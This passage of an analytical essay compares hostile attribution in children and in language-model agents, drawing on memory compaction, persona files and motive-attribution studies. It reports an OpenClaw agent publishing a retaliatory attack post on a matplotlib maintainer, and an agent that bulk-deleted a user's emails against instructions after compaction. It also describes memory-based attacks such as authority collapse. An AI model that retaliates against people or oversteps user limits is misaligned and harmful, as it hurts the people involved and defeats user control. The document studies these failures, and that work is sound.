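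Changing models can separate the reasoning from the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot read Fable's reasoning and continues with the messages alone. If the developer switches back, Fable can read its earlier reasoning again. An accusation in a message would survive the switch to Opus, but Opus would not have access to any doubts that Fable had expressed only in its reasoning.

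The same page advises developers who remove planted text from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning that followed it. This fits the earlier evidence that deleting a withdrawn statement is not enough if later text already uses its content.

### How compaction can harden a guess

Every model has a maximum context length, and a long task can reach it. The usual response is compaction, in which a model writes a shorter summary to replace the earlier text. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) treats this as a function *C* that turns one text into another, with a compression ratio

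*r* = |input| / |output|.

Summarizing a 100,000-token session in 5,000 tokens gives a compression ratio of 20. From then on, the model works from the summary *C*(*x*) instead of the original text *x*, so whatever the summary omits can no longer affect the agent unless the agent consults a record outside its context.

The following example is invented. A reviewer has closed an agent's proposed change without discussing the code.

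| Stage | Text in the agent's context |
|---|---|
| During the session | "Closed with no technical comments. The reviewer may feel threatened by automated contributions, or this may be project policy. Check the policy." |
| After one compaction | "Closed with no technical comments. The reviewer may feel threatened." |
| After a second compaction | "The reviewer is hostile." |

The first summary leaves out the innocent explanation and the plan to check it, and the second turns a possible feeling into a settled attitude, though neither is an absurd way to shorten the text above it. An agent given only the last line has no reason to look up the policy.

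Once compaction drops a qualification such as "may", a later summary cannot restore it from the text, although the model could happen to add a new one. If each compaction has an 80% chance of keeping the word, the chance that it survives five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. People also simplify a story as they retell it, but someone who has told it five times can often still recall, if pressed, that they were not sure at the time.

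*Facts as First Class Objects* also found that summaries lose exact figures, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keep the generalisations. For example, a summary may record that a drug acts on several related proteins but drop the values that show which ones it acts on effectively. The study measured recall of facts, so applying it to guesses about motives is an extrapolation, but the difference between "may feel threatened" and "is hostile" is the kind of distinction that short summaries tend to lose.

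In most systems, a model decides what to keep. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that any mistake in that decision becomes permanent in the memory. Some developers now train models to compact well, but the training rewards good average results and can neglect details that matter only occasionally. Ordinary programming work seldom raises the question of how the agent knows that the reviewer is hostile, so a summary could omit the answer for a long time without lowering the agent's measured performance.

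Instructions can disappear as well. In an account reposted by Simon Willison (2026), Summer Yue described asking an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting messages in bulk. It continued despite several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

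Her experience seems to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which collects results from several teams, reports tests in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. On a programming benchmark, replacing old tool results with short placeholders worked as well as summarising and cost less, which suggests that the damage comes more from rewriting text than from shortening it. After compaction, an agent could therefore still suspect a colleague but no longer have the instruction to ask before acting on that suspicion.

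### Memory files and memory products

Compaction lets one session continue, but developers usually rely on memory files to carry information into a new one. OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on a computer and connects it to messaging apps, stores nearly everything about the agent in plain text. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes the main files. SOUL.md holds the agent's personality and values, MEMORY.md holds what it selects to keep, and a folder of daily logs records what happened. Each session starts with these files in the agent's context. The agent can edit all of them, and it periodically reviews the logs and copies what seems important into MEMORY.md. It may therefore rewrite a remark about a reviewer several times before a new session loads it.

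In commercial products with memory features, a model extracts "facts" from conversations and stores them, and the program retrieves the ones that look relevant to a later chat. If someone complains about her manager on a bad day, weeks later the chatbot may advise her on a holiday request as if the manager were against her.

Agents seem to rely more on how a stored memory is worded than on where it came from. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), condensing memories turned hearsay into confident statements. When agents used these memories to decide who should have access to a system or whether to approve budgets, they responded to how confidently a memory was phrased and made little distinction between sources. People are prone to a version of this error called source amnesia, in which they remember a claim but forget where they heard it. A person can sometimes still work out who the source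 must have been, but an agent whose memory contains only the claim has no information with which to do so.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related failure called authority collapse, in which the condensed memory keeps a claim but drops the limits on how far anyone should rely on it. It appeared in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. *Manufactured Confidence* expresses less hope for such fixes, because an attacker can write a confident falsehood to begin with, and recommends that agents never base a decision on a single memory. A grudge can also start without an attacker, when an agent saves its own guess about a reviewer without the "may" and the guess then has the same form as a fact.

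A memory file can also preserve a conflict after it has been resolved. When facts changed over time, agents that only added new entries did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that revoked the contradicted entries stayed accurate. By analogy, an agent that writes "the reviewer and I have settled this" below "the reviewer is hostile" would do better to delete the older line. A person who reconciles with a colleague can't delete the earlier judgment this way, and may stay wary without wanting to.

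Text that an agent has published is harder to remove than its context or memory files. The agent may find its own blog post in a search, or get a notification that somebody has replied to an old comment. Even if its memory files are empty, it can then have a whole quarrel back in its context within minutes. If a company collects the post for training, an accusation in it could also slightly affect a later model's weights.

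### An agent's quarrel with a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun left a public record that involves most of these routes. It had opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. The change was to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and responded to an issue that the project had marked as suitable for beginners.

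The agent blamed nobody else in its first post about the request, *First Open Source Contribution* (10 February 2026). It had used a script to replace all 52 uses of one function across 20 files with faster alternatives, and the project's automatic checks failed almost at once. The agent called this a "blind replacement" that had ignored how the function treats arrays of different shapes. By the next day it had described a narrower change in three files, which in its tests cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (36%).

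Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the issue was meant for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a four-post series on his blog, he explained that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also spent longer writing up the issue than it would have taken him to fix it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

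The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him for prejudice and gatekeeping. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the account then responded to the closure of its request with a link to the post. *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* (404 Media) quotes the agent's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". As evidence of hypocrisy, the agent cited the project's acceptance of a 25% speed-up that Shambaugh had written.

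Shambaugh had given a reason for the rejection, but the agent replaced it with another. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log of the episode published on 11 February, the agent attributed the rejection to "ego and insecurity" and to his feeling threatened by AI. This was a more extreme interpretation than the hostile attributions in Dodge's experiments, where the boys most prone to misreading had heard no motive.

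The log also shows how an interpretation can become more durable. The agent listed making the post "a permanent public record" among its actions under the heading "Counterattack". It recorded as lessons that a person's contribution history can serve as a weapon and that it should "fight back". Its next steps were to see whether Shambaugh "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors. A later session that loaded this page would start with a judgment of Shambaugh and a plan for dealing with him, though nobody has shown that any session did so.

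The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. By then other people had adopted its interpretation. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

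### The operator's account and Shambaugh's odds

Six days after the attack, the person running the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh discussed the statement in his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, blog often and schedule its own reminders to check for replies on GitHub, where the code is hosted. They switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

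The operator said they rarely sent more than five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator replied, "you should act more professional." The statement as reproduced also includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where "did" is probably a slip for "did not". The operator's apology to Shambaugh was conditional, beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

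The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which begins by telling the agent that it is important and a "scientific programming God". The instructions include "Don't stand down", "Don't be an asshole", and directions to champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" the agent. Near the end, the file tells the agent "Each session, you wake up fresh" and explains that the files are its memory and that it should update them. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document was. It contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

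The operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added to the file or changed. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md invites the agent to revise it, and this agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up ideas. The file's instructions require the agent to tell the user about any changes, but nobody has produced such a message. It is also unclear how much agents usually rewrite their soul files. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the owner of another OpenClaw agent found that its soul file was mostly the standard text, with a short section of things it had learned.

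Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the agent did act autonomously, he thought the operator had most likely written some of the combative lines and the agent had added or altered others.

Shambaugh's best evidence for autonomy is the agent's activity on GitHub. The third post, on The Shamblog, shows it working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack coming eight hours in. The research and the long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. This is strong evidence against a human writing everything, and so supports the low 5%, but it is much weaker evidence against a directed attack, because the operator could have sent a one-line order during an otherwise automated run. Shambaugh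 had little evidence about whether that happened except the operator's word, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. He also took the absence of further attacks as evidence against deliberate trolling.

### Wounded pride or a persona file

Anyone who read only the posts would probably blame wounded pride. The agent had worked on the code, had some reason to think it was good, and was turned away because it was an AI. Shambaugh's early guess was similar, that the agent had interpreted the rejection as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful. The other explanation is that SOUL.md described a character who never backs down and treats opposition as bullying, and when the code was rejected, the model wrote what such a character would write.

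The self-critical post of 10 February doesn't help to choose between the two explanations. A proud person can take a failed automatic check calmly and still resent a refusal, and the file's warning about bullies applies to humans and AI, not to build errors. But the explanations predict different things about what happens next.

| Event | If the cause was wounded pride | If the cause was the file and the notice |
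|---|---|---|
| Apology | Comes after cooling off or seeing the other side, and some resentment remains | Comes after new text, such as criticism, and holds only while that text or a record of it is in the context |
| Change of model | Ends the grievance, if it was a state of the model that read the notice | Leaves the hostility in place, if the new model follows the same file |
| Edited file | Does little once the offence has been taken | Removes the hostility from later sessions, if no other text brings it back |

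The agent apologised within the same 59 hours, after people had criticised it. That is quick for someone cooling off, but people do sometimes apologise on the same day, and there is no log to establish whether the operator had already called for professionalism. The agent's later conduct doesn't quite fit either account. It would be expected to keep taking digs at Shambaugh if it resented him, or to attack again if its file was unchanged and another maintainer refused its work. It continued submitting code, but Shambaugh knew of no further attacks. A saved correction would explain this. In a later GitHub comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens on arguing. But the comment was muddled about who had given the guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it.

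An agent's model can be replaced during a dispute, which has no counterpart in human quarrels. The replacement gets the files and messages but none of the earlier model's internal activity, and usually none of its private reasoning if the two models come from different companies. How the replacement treats the reviewer also depends on its own training, which tends to make models charitable about other people's motives. The operator habitually switched models, so this case could have been a natural experiment, but the public record does not identify the model that wrote either the attack or the apology. If different models wrote them, the apology is not evidence that the model which wrote the attack had reconsidered.

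The missing history of SOUL.md causes a worse problem, because the order of events could be the reverse of what the file suggests. The line "Don't stand down" may have been there before the rejection and helped cause the attack. But the agent could edit the file, and on 11 February it published the lesson that it should fight back, so it may have added the line as a result of the quarrel. The agent's own account doesn't settle the question, since it posted that it wrote the document, "Or maybe it was written for me." Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but he received only one version.

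Both explanations could also be partly right. Telling an agent that it is a programming god gives it more at stake in a rejection, which changes what Lazarus calls the primary appraisal, and a persona file might well produce internal states like those Sofroniew and colleagues measured. Nobody recorded this agent's internal activity, and perhaps nobody could have, since the operator used several companies' models.

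Researchers could send the same rejection notice to hundreds of fresh agents, with and without the combative lines in SOUL.md and on several models, and count the attacks. That would show how often such a file leads to an attack, but it would not establish what happened on 11 February, because nobody has published the operator's messages, the memory files, the private reasoning or the version of SOUL.md that the agent had loaded when it read Shambaugh's reply.

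## Personal history in people and trained defaults in models

If researchers sent the matplotlib rejection notice to hundreds of human programmers, most would probably shrug it off, and a few would decide that the maintainer was hostile to them. Psychologists would look to the programmers' pasts for part of the explanation, because people who have met a lot of real hostility tend to expect more of it. Hundreds of fresh copies of one agent would also reply in different ways because sampling is random, but the copies would have no differences in personal history to explain that variation.

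### How far suspicion is a trait in children

Most studies of hostile attribution ask children about ambiguous stories, as Orobio de Castro's team did. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, combined 219 effect sizes from 111 studies, with 29,272 participants. More aggressive children made more hostile attributions, with an average effect of *d* = 0.33 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.39). For two groups of equal size, an effect of *d* corresponds to a correlation of

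*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4),

which here is about 0.16. Hostile attribution therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variance in aggression. The link is real, since 186 of the 219 effects pointed the same way, but a child's answers to such stories say little about how that particular child will behave.

The effect also varied widely between studies. It was 0.27 in ordinary samples and 0.48 among children referred to clinics. It was 0.61 in samples of aggressive children whose peers also rejected them, compared with 0.30 in samples selected only for aggression.

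Verhoef and colleagues conclude that hostile attribution is a general disposition, because the link was about as strong when the other child in the story was a stranger as when it was a friend or classmate. This evidence is indirect, because the averages come from different studies with different children and don't show that a child who suspects strangers also suspects friends. Only four effect sizes concerned disliked peers, where a grudge against a particular person would be easiest to see.

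The evidence on emotional engagement is more striking, but there is less of it. When children dealt with a real peer in the room, the effect was 1.33, equivalent to a correlation of 0.55, while different kinds of story gave effects of 0.23 to 0.44. But the 1.33 comes from three effect sizes in two studies, with 57 children in total. The effects also did not rise steadily with engagement. Stories that children read for themselves gave a larger effect than videos, which ought to be at least as absorbing. The experiments that threatened or angered boys support the same idea but have their own weaknesses.

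A trait theory makes claims about how one person responds across situations and about how people differ from one another. Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) tested both in *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*. They followed 1,299 children from 12 communities in nine countries over four years, and in the third year gave each child ten stories about an ambiguous provocation. In every community, a given child was more likely to predict hitting back in the stories where that child saw hostile intent. Children who saw hostile intent more often than other children also had more chronic behaviour problems, according to both their mothers and themselves, even after the team controlled for earlier aggression. The children only predicted what they would do in the stories, but the mothers' ratings are a useful independent check.

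A child's suspicion also varies from week to week. In *Capturing mechanisms of change* (Alsem, Keulen and colleagues, 2022), 223 Dutch schoolchildren filled in a short report once a week for four weeks. Differences between children accounted for 54.5% of the variance in hostile attribution, and weekly changes within children for the other 45.5%. In weeks when children made more hostile attributions than usual, they also reported more aggression of their own (β = 0.30).

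The weekly questions were imprecise, though. Children rated statements such as "This week people were mean to me", and a child might agree because people had been mean. The weekly scores correlated only 0.15 to 0.24 with the usual story measure. The 45.5% must therefore include both accurate reports of a bad week and measurement error.

### Where a suspicious child learns it

In Dodge's account, a child whose parents hit her benefits from noticing anger early and assuming the worst. The habit becomes a problem when she applies it to a classmate who bumped into her by accident.

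Testing whether early abuse leads to later aggression requires information about the early years collected before the aggression appears, because adults asked about a violent past may remember it selectively. In *Mechanisms in the cycle of violence*, Dodge, Bates and Pettit followed a representative sample of 309 children and found that early physical abuse raised the risk of later aggression. The abused children later attributed hostile intent to others more often, which statistically explained part of the link.

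*A defensive mindset* (Dodge, Bai and colleagues, 2022) extended the follow-up into adulthood, tracking two groups of children from age five into their early thirties. One group had 463 children from poor, high-risk communities. The other had 585 children and was more middle-class. The defensive mindset is a combined measure of how children read others' emotions, whether they attribute hostile intent, whether aggressive responses come to mind, and whether they expect aggression to work. It accounted for 38% of the association between early abuse and adult imprisonment in the first group and 29% in the second. For rejection by peers, the figures were 14% and 7%.

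Hostile attribution is only one of the four ingredients, so its share must be smaller or at least harder to isolate. Families in which parents abuse children also differ from other families in more ways than any statistical model can control for. Still, the results were broadly similar in two quite different groups.

People may also learn to interpret others' actions charitably. In a Brazilian birth cohort described in *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds attributed hostile intent, and those who did were no more aggressive at six or seven than those who didn't. One explanation is that nearly all small children start by assuming that harm is deliberate, and most gradually learn that it can be accidental. Children were also more likely to attribute hostile intent if their mothers did.

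The two-thirds figure depends partly on the question, which was whether the character was mean. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a study in which young children first explained in their own words why another child had, for example, ruined their drawing. Only 15% of their answers were hostile, and 58% were benign.

Older children rely on what they have learned when a situation gives them little information. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, aggressive adolescents interpreted ambiguous words in a neutral tone of voice as more hostile than others did. They did not do so for friendly words in an unfriendly tone, which gave them more information. They seemed to draw on experience to interpret the less informative remarks.

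A language model also has to fill such gaps. Its default attribution is the motive it ascribes to someone when the text gives no particular reason to infer one. This default comes from the model's training, since it has no childhood to draw on.

### A whistleblower's motives

Most of what is known about default attribution in models comes from two studies that use a whistleblowing scenario. In the scenario, the reader is a physician at a clinic where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills the insurer for treatments that never happened. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, he either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities, or a national newspaper. The reader then rates twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, with three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and intent to harm.

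Whistleblowing suits the purpose because people are ambivalent about it. They may admire Dr Bauer and still suspect that he held a grudge against Dr Schmitt. A team led by Brotzeller had already collected ratings of the scenario from two samples of 125 and 742 people.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared people's judgments with those of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scenario in which Dr Bauer either reports a fraud or stays silent. The models largely agreed with people about which choices reflected well on his character. But averaged across all conditions, they rated his concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and his intent to harm 1.07 points lower. People rated his intent to harm 0.66 points higher when he reported the fraud than when he stayed silent, and his concern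 for others no higher. Every model rated his concern for others higher when he reported it, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

People who thought Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague judged his character somewhat less favourably. This association was weaker in four of the five models, perhaps partly because the models' ratings bunched near the end of the scale, leaving little variation to measure.

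Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar profile in newer models. They tested Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all ten models, including the five tested earlier, rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The difference was less consistent for duty, because the Claude models' ratings stayed within 0.4 points of people's except when he went to the newspaper.

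Gemma's charity was selective and went to the person who did what most people would approve of. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma gave lower ratings than people did on all four motives, including the two good ones.

### Whether the model hides its suspicions

A low rating for malice could mean that the model forms no suspicion, or that training has taught it not to express one. The difference matters for agents because an unexpressed suspicion could still affect what they do. Wu and Shi compared the two possibilities by measuring Gemma's internal activity and its rating at the same point, just before it produced its answer.

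To measure the activity they needed texts with known motives. They wrote about 70 everyday events, such as someone telling a coach or landlord about a problem, in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person did it. From the model's activity on these texts they trained a probe for each motive. The rating was the average of the six possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each,

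*R* = Σₖ *k* · *p*(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 6.

A probe's output and a rating have different units, so Wu and Shi converted each to an index:

index = (reading − *A*₀) / (*A*₁ − *A*₀).

*A*₁ is the average reading on texts that state the motive, and *A*₀ is the average on texts that state its opposite. Intent to harm serves as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. An index of 1 therefore means that Dr Bauer's motive registers as strongly as one the text states. A rating well below the internal reading would suggest that the model was withholding something.

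| Motive | Told compliance office: internal reading | Told compliance office: rating | Told authorities: internal reading | Told authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Gemma's ratings roughly matched the low internal readings for the two bad motives but far exceeded the readings for the two good ones. It rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of characters whose texts said outright that they acted from duty. Its charitable view of motives therefore seems to come from both a weak internal signal of malice and exaggeration of virtue in its answers.

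Low readings could also mean that the probe cannot detect malice, so Wu and Shi tested it by adding a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. The internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. Going to the newspaper raised the internal reading to 0.53 without any added sentence, so Gemma does represent some malice when the act itself looks more aggressive.

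The evidence against a hidden suspicion is good but not conclusive. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and for intent to harm, the two estimated gaps (−0.12 and −0.15) lie at the edge of their 95% intervals, so a small amount of holding back remains possible. The probe also detects only one kind of signal, a straight-line direction in the model's activity, and Wu and Shi could not run it on the Claude models because their weights are private.

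Steering Gemma towards the hostile-motive texts raised its average rating of malice to the human level and its rating of self-interest to about the human level. The same steering also raised its rating of concern for others, which was already above the human level. Steering along a single motive never reproduced the whole pattern of human ratings.

### One sentence about a grudge

A rating scale suggests motives that a reader might not have thought of. In an earlier study by Brotzeller's team, 201 people instead explained in their own words why an insurance employee acted as he or she did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. They also tried adding either a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues or one of similar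 length about him moving an armchair closer to a window. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

| What the employee did | People naming a hostile motive | Gemma, original story | Gemma, armchair sentence | Gemma, grudge sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it inside the company | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
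| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Gemma can readily attribute malice but almost never does so unprompted. Adding a sentence about an armchair instead of a grudge had little effect on how often it named hostile motives, so the grudge itself made most of the difference. The armchair sentence did considerably change which innocent explanation Gemma chose. The share naming duty rose from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported inside the company and fell from 35% to 9% when he told the regulator.

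A grudge is a good reason to suspect a hostile motive. Nobody tested the grudge sentence on people, so the table doesn't show whether Gemma responded to it more strongly than they would have.

A figure of about 10% for the human participants could mean that one person in ten is habitually suspicious, or that everyone is suspicious one time in ten. Each participant answered only once, so the data fit either reading, though the research on children suggests some of each. Only the second reading applies to Gemma, because the same model wrote all 100 completions.

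### Stable answers and unstable questionnaires

Researchers usually use personality questionnaires to study whether a model has a stable character more generally. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in English and in Chinese. Each model's answers agreed closely between runs, and the team could identify the model from its pattern of answers. Most models scored low on dominance and sadistic impulses and high on concern for people in general, which fits the charity towards Dr Bauer.

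Models from the same developer did not always have similar profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost indistinguishable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller Lite version were clearly different. About 13% of the questions never received a usable answer, often when they assumed a social life or feelings. Changing the language also shifted the profiles.

Agreement between repeated runs is less impressive in a model than in a person, because nothing happens to a model between runs. Changing the prompt is a harder test, and models are less consistent under it. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which scores shifted with paraphrasing, question order and the preceding conversation. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that questionnaires were the most prompt-sensitive of the methods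 it compared. A measure taken from internal activity varied least, although a consistent measure can still be wrong about behaviour.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable over about four months of fortnightly testing, but a prompt that assigned it a character could shift them. *Stable Personas* (2026) shows a similar contrast for symptoms of attention deficit. Without an assigned persona, models' self-ratings averaged 14.7 and ranged from 0 to 22. When the prompt specified severe symptoms as scale scores, the self-ratings averaged 30.1 and never fell below 23. The default self-ratings also matched behaviour poorly, since observers' ratings of the same models averaged only 2.2.

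A model is therefore stable only in how it responds to a given prompt. A human trait is supposed to persist across situations, and psychologists would not usually expect one sentence of instruction to replace it. But children's hostile attributions also change from week to week and depend on how the question is worded, so for any single measurement the difference between people and models is one of degree. The difference is larger when researchers compare many individuals.

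### One disposition in every copy

Gemma's default attribution has to come from its weights, because the original story contained no reason to prefer an innocent motive. Which part of training produced this default is unknown. Wu and Shi also tested Gemma before its assistant training. That version's ratings fell in too narrow a range for a useful comparison, but its internal readings of malice were no higher than the assistant version's. The default may therefore come partly from the text Gemma first learned from, as well as from its later assistant training.

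Every copy of a model has the same weights, which removes the variation that the human trait theory is meant to explain. That theory concerns the share of variance that lies between individuals,

share = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between measures how much individuals differ on average and σ²_within how much each one varies. The diary study gives a share of 0.545. For copies of one model that receive the same set of contexts, σ²_between is zero, and so is the share. The copies may give different answers on a particular occasion, but only through the luck of sampling.

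A hostile attribution score can help predict which child in a class will be fighting next year, but not which copy of an agent will cause trouble once all the copies' contexts have been cleared. A thousand runs of one model are like one participant questioned a thousand times. To find out whether more suspicious models are also more aggressive, researchers would need to test many different models, and even ten is a small sample when some are near-duplicates.

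Assigning each run a persona does not solve this. In Wu and Dreher's study, the simulated respondents differed in age, gender and student status, but an age difference of almost 16 years changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. A fuller biography might have a larger effect, since the grudge sentence shows how much relevant history can matter. Nobody in these studies told the model that its character had grown up with violent parents.

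Agents with different memory files come closer to having different pasts. If one has notes on a dozen bad-tempered reviewers and another has none, they may well interpret the next rejection differently. But if a developer swaps the two files, the agents' dispositions will swap too. An abused child, by contrast, carries the effects of abuse into a new school, even if the teachers and classmates know nothing about it.

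The part of Dodge's theory about how a single child responds across situations is easier to test on a model. A researcher could give one model many ambiguous stories and check whether it chooses retaliation more often in those where it sees malice. The test compares responses to different stories, so it works even if all copies of the model are identical.

Shared weights also change the practical risk. A school with a few highly suspicious children still has many others who can calm conflicts. If training gave a model a default of assuming hostility, every copy would have it from the start, and two copies working together might each treat the other's mistakes as attacks.

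### When the model is the one provoked

In the whistleblower studies, the model judges a stranger who has done nothing to it. Hostile attribution, as Dodge uses the term, concerns an act that harms the person judging it, and some theories hold that the processes behind children's aggression operate only when the child is personally involved. Dr Bauer is also an unusually sympathetic subject because he exposes a fraud. A model that judges him charitably may not be as charitable towards a colleague who has just deleted its work.

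It is unclear whether anyone has run the standard human test with a model as the injured party, though the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which psychologists use with adults, would be easy to adapt. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models to score people's answers rather than as respondents. The matplotlib agent attributed hostile motives after a rejection, but its persona file may have encouraged this, so the case cannot show what a model would do by default.

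An experiment could reuse the scenario of the missing file in the shared folder and vary only who owns the file. It would belong either to the model under test or to a third agent whose work the model is reviewing. The model would explain what happened, then choose whether to ask, restore the file or lock the second agent out. If the model's charity is a general default, its explanations should be equally charitable in both versions. If it is more suspicious when its own file is missing, the whistleblower results underestimate how hostile agents can be.

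## How much wording changes the interpretation

A researcher has to describe a missing file to a model in words, and a different description might lead the model to explain it differently. Researchers often say that language models are far more sensitive to wording than people are. If so, a model may interpret an event as hostile only because of how it was phrased, and a theory about what events mean to people would predict that interpretation poorly. But Wu and Shi cite a study as showing that small rewordings affect people far more than models. These claims concern different kinds of rewording, so they conflict less than they seem to.

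### Three ways to reword a rejection

Suppose an agent reads "The reviewer closed your request without merging it" and has to explain why. A researcher could change the prompt by adding information, assigning a role, or altering only its form.

| Change | Example | What it tells the agent about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Adding "He told a colleague last week that he wanted this agent gone" | That he may be hostile |
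| Role | Adding "You are a proud engineer who never lets an insult pass" | Nothing, but it gives the agent a character to play |
| Form | Writing "Request closed, not merged", or listing "project policy" after "personal dislike" among the possible answers | Nothing |

Gemma became more suspicious when one added sentence mentioned a grudge, as a sensible reader would. A person asked to play a proud engineer would also answer differently. But the order in which possible answers are listed is no evidence about the reviewer. If changing that order changes a model's explanation but not a person's, the human theory will mispredict the model. Being more sensitive to form than people are would therefore be a clear structural difference, while sensitivity to information or roles need not be.

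Form and meaning are sometimes hard to separate. "Turned down" sounds gentler than "rejected", and a curt layout could be a sign of annoyance. People also react to form. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said that one programme would save 200 for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said instead that 400 would die under that programme, only 22% did. Researchers therefore have to measure how much form affects people before they can say that it affects models more.

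### Formatting and the scoring of answers

Much of the case against models goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the instructions, examples and questions the same and changed only such things as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". For each task they measured the spread,

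spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy,

across equivalent formats. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In the worst case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the bad formats were not simply hard to read.

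These models are now old, and the scoring may have exaggerated the problem. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers, rather than evaluating its written answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across templates.

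Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human raters checked a sample of 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either correct under all 12 templates or incorrect under all 12. On graduate-level science, this figure was only 52%. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain why the other questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

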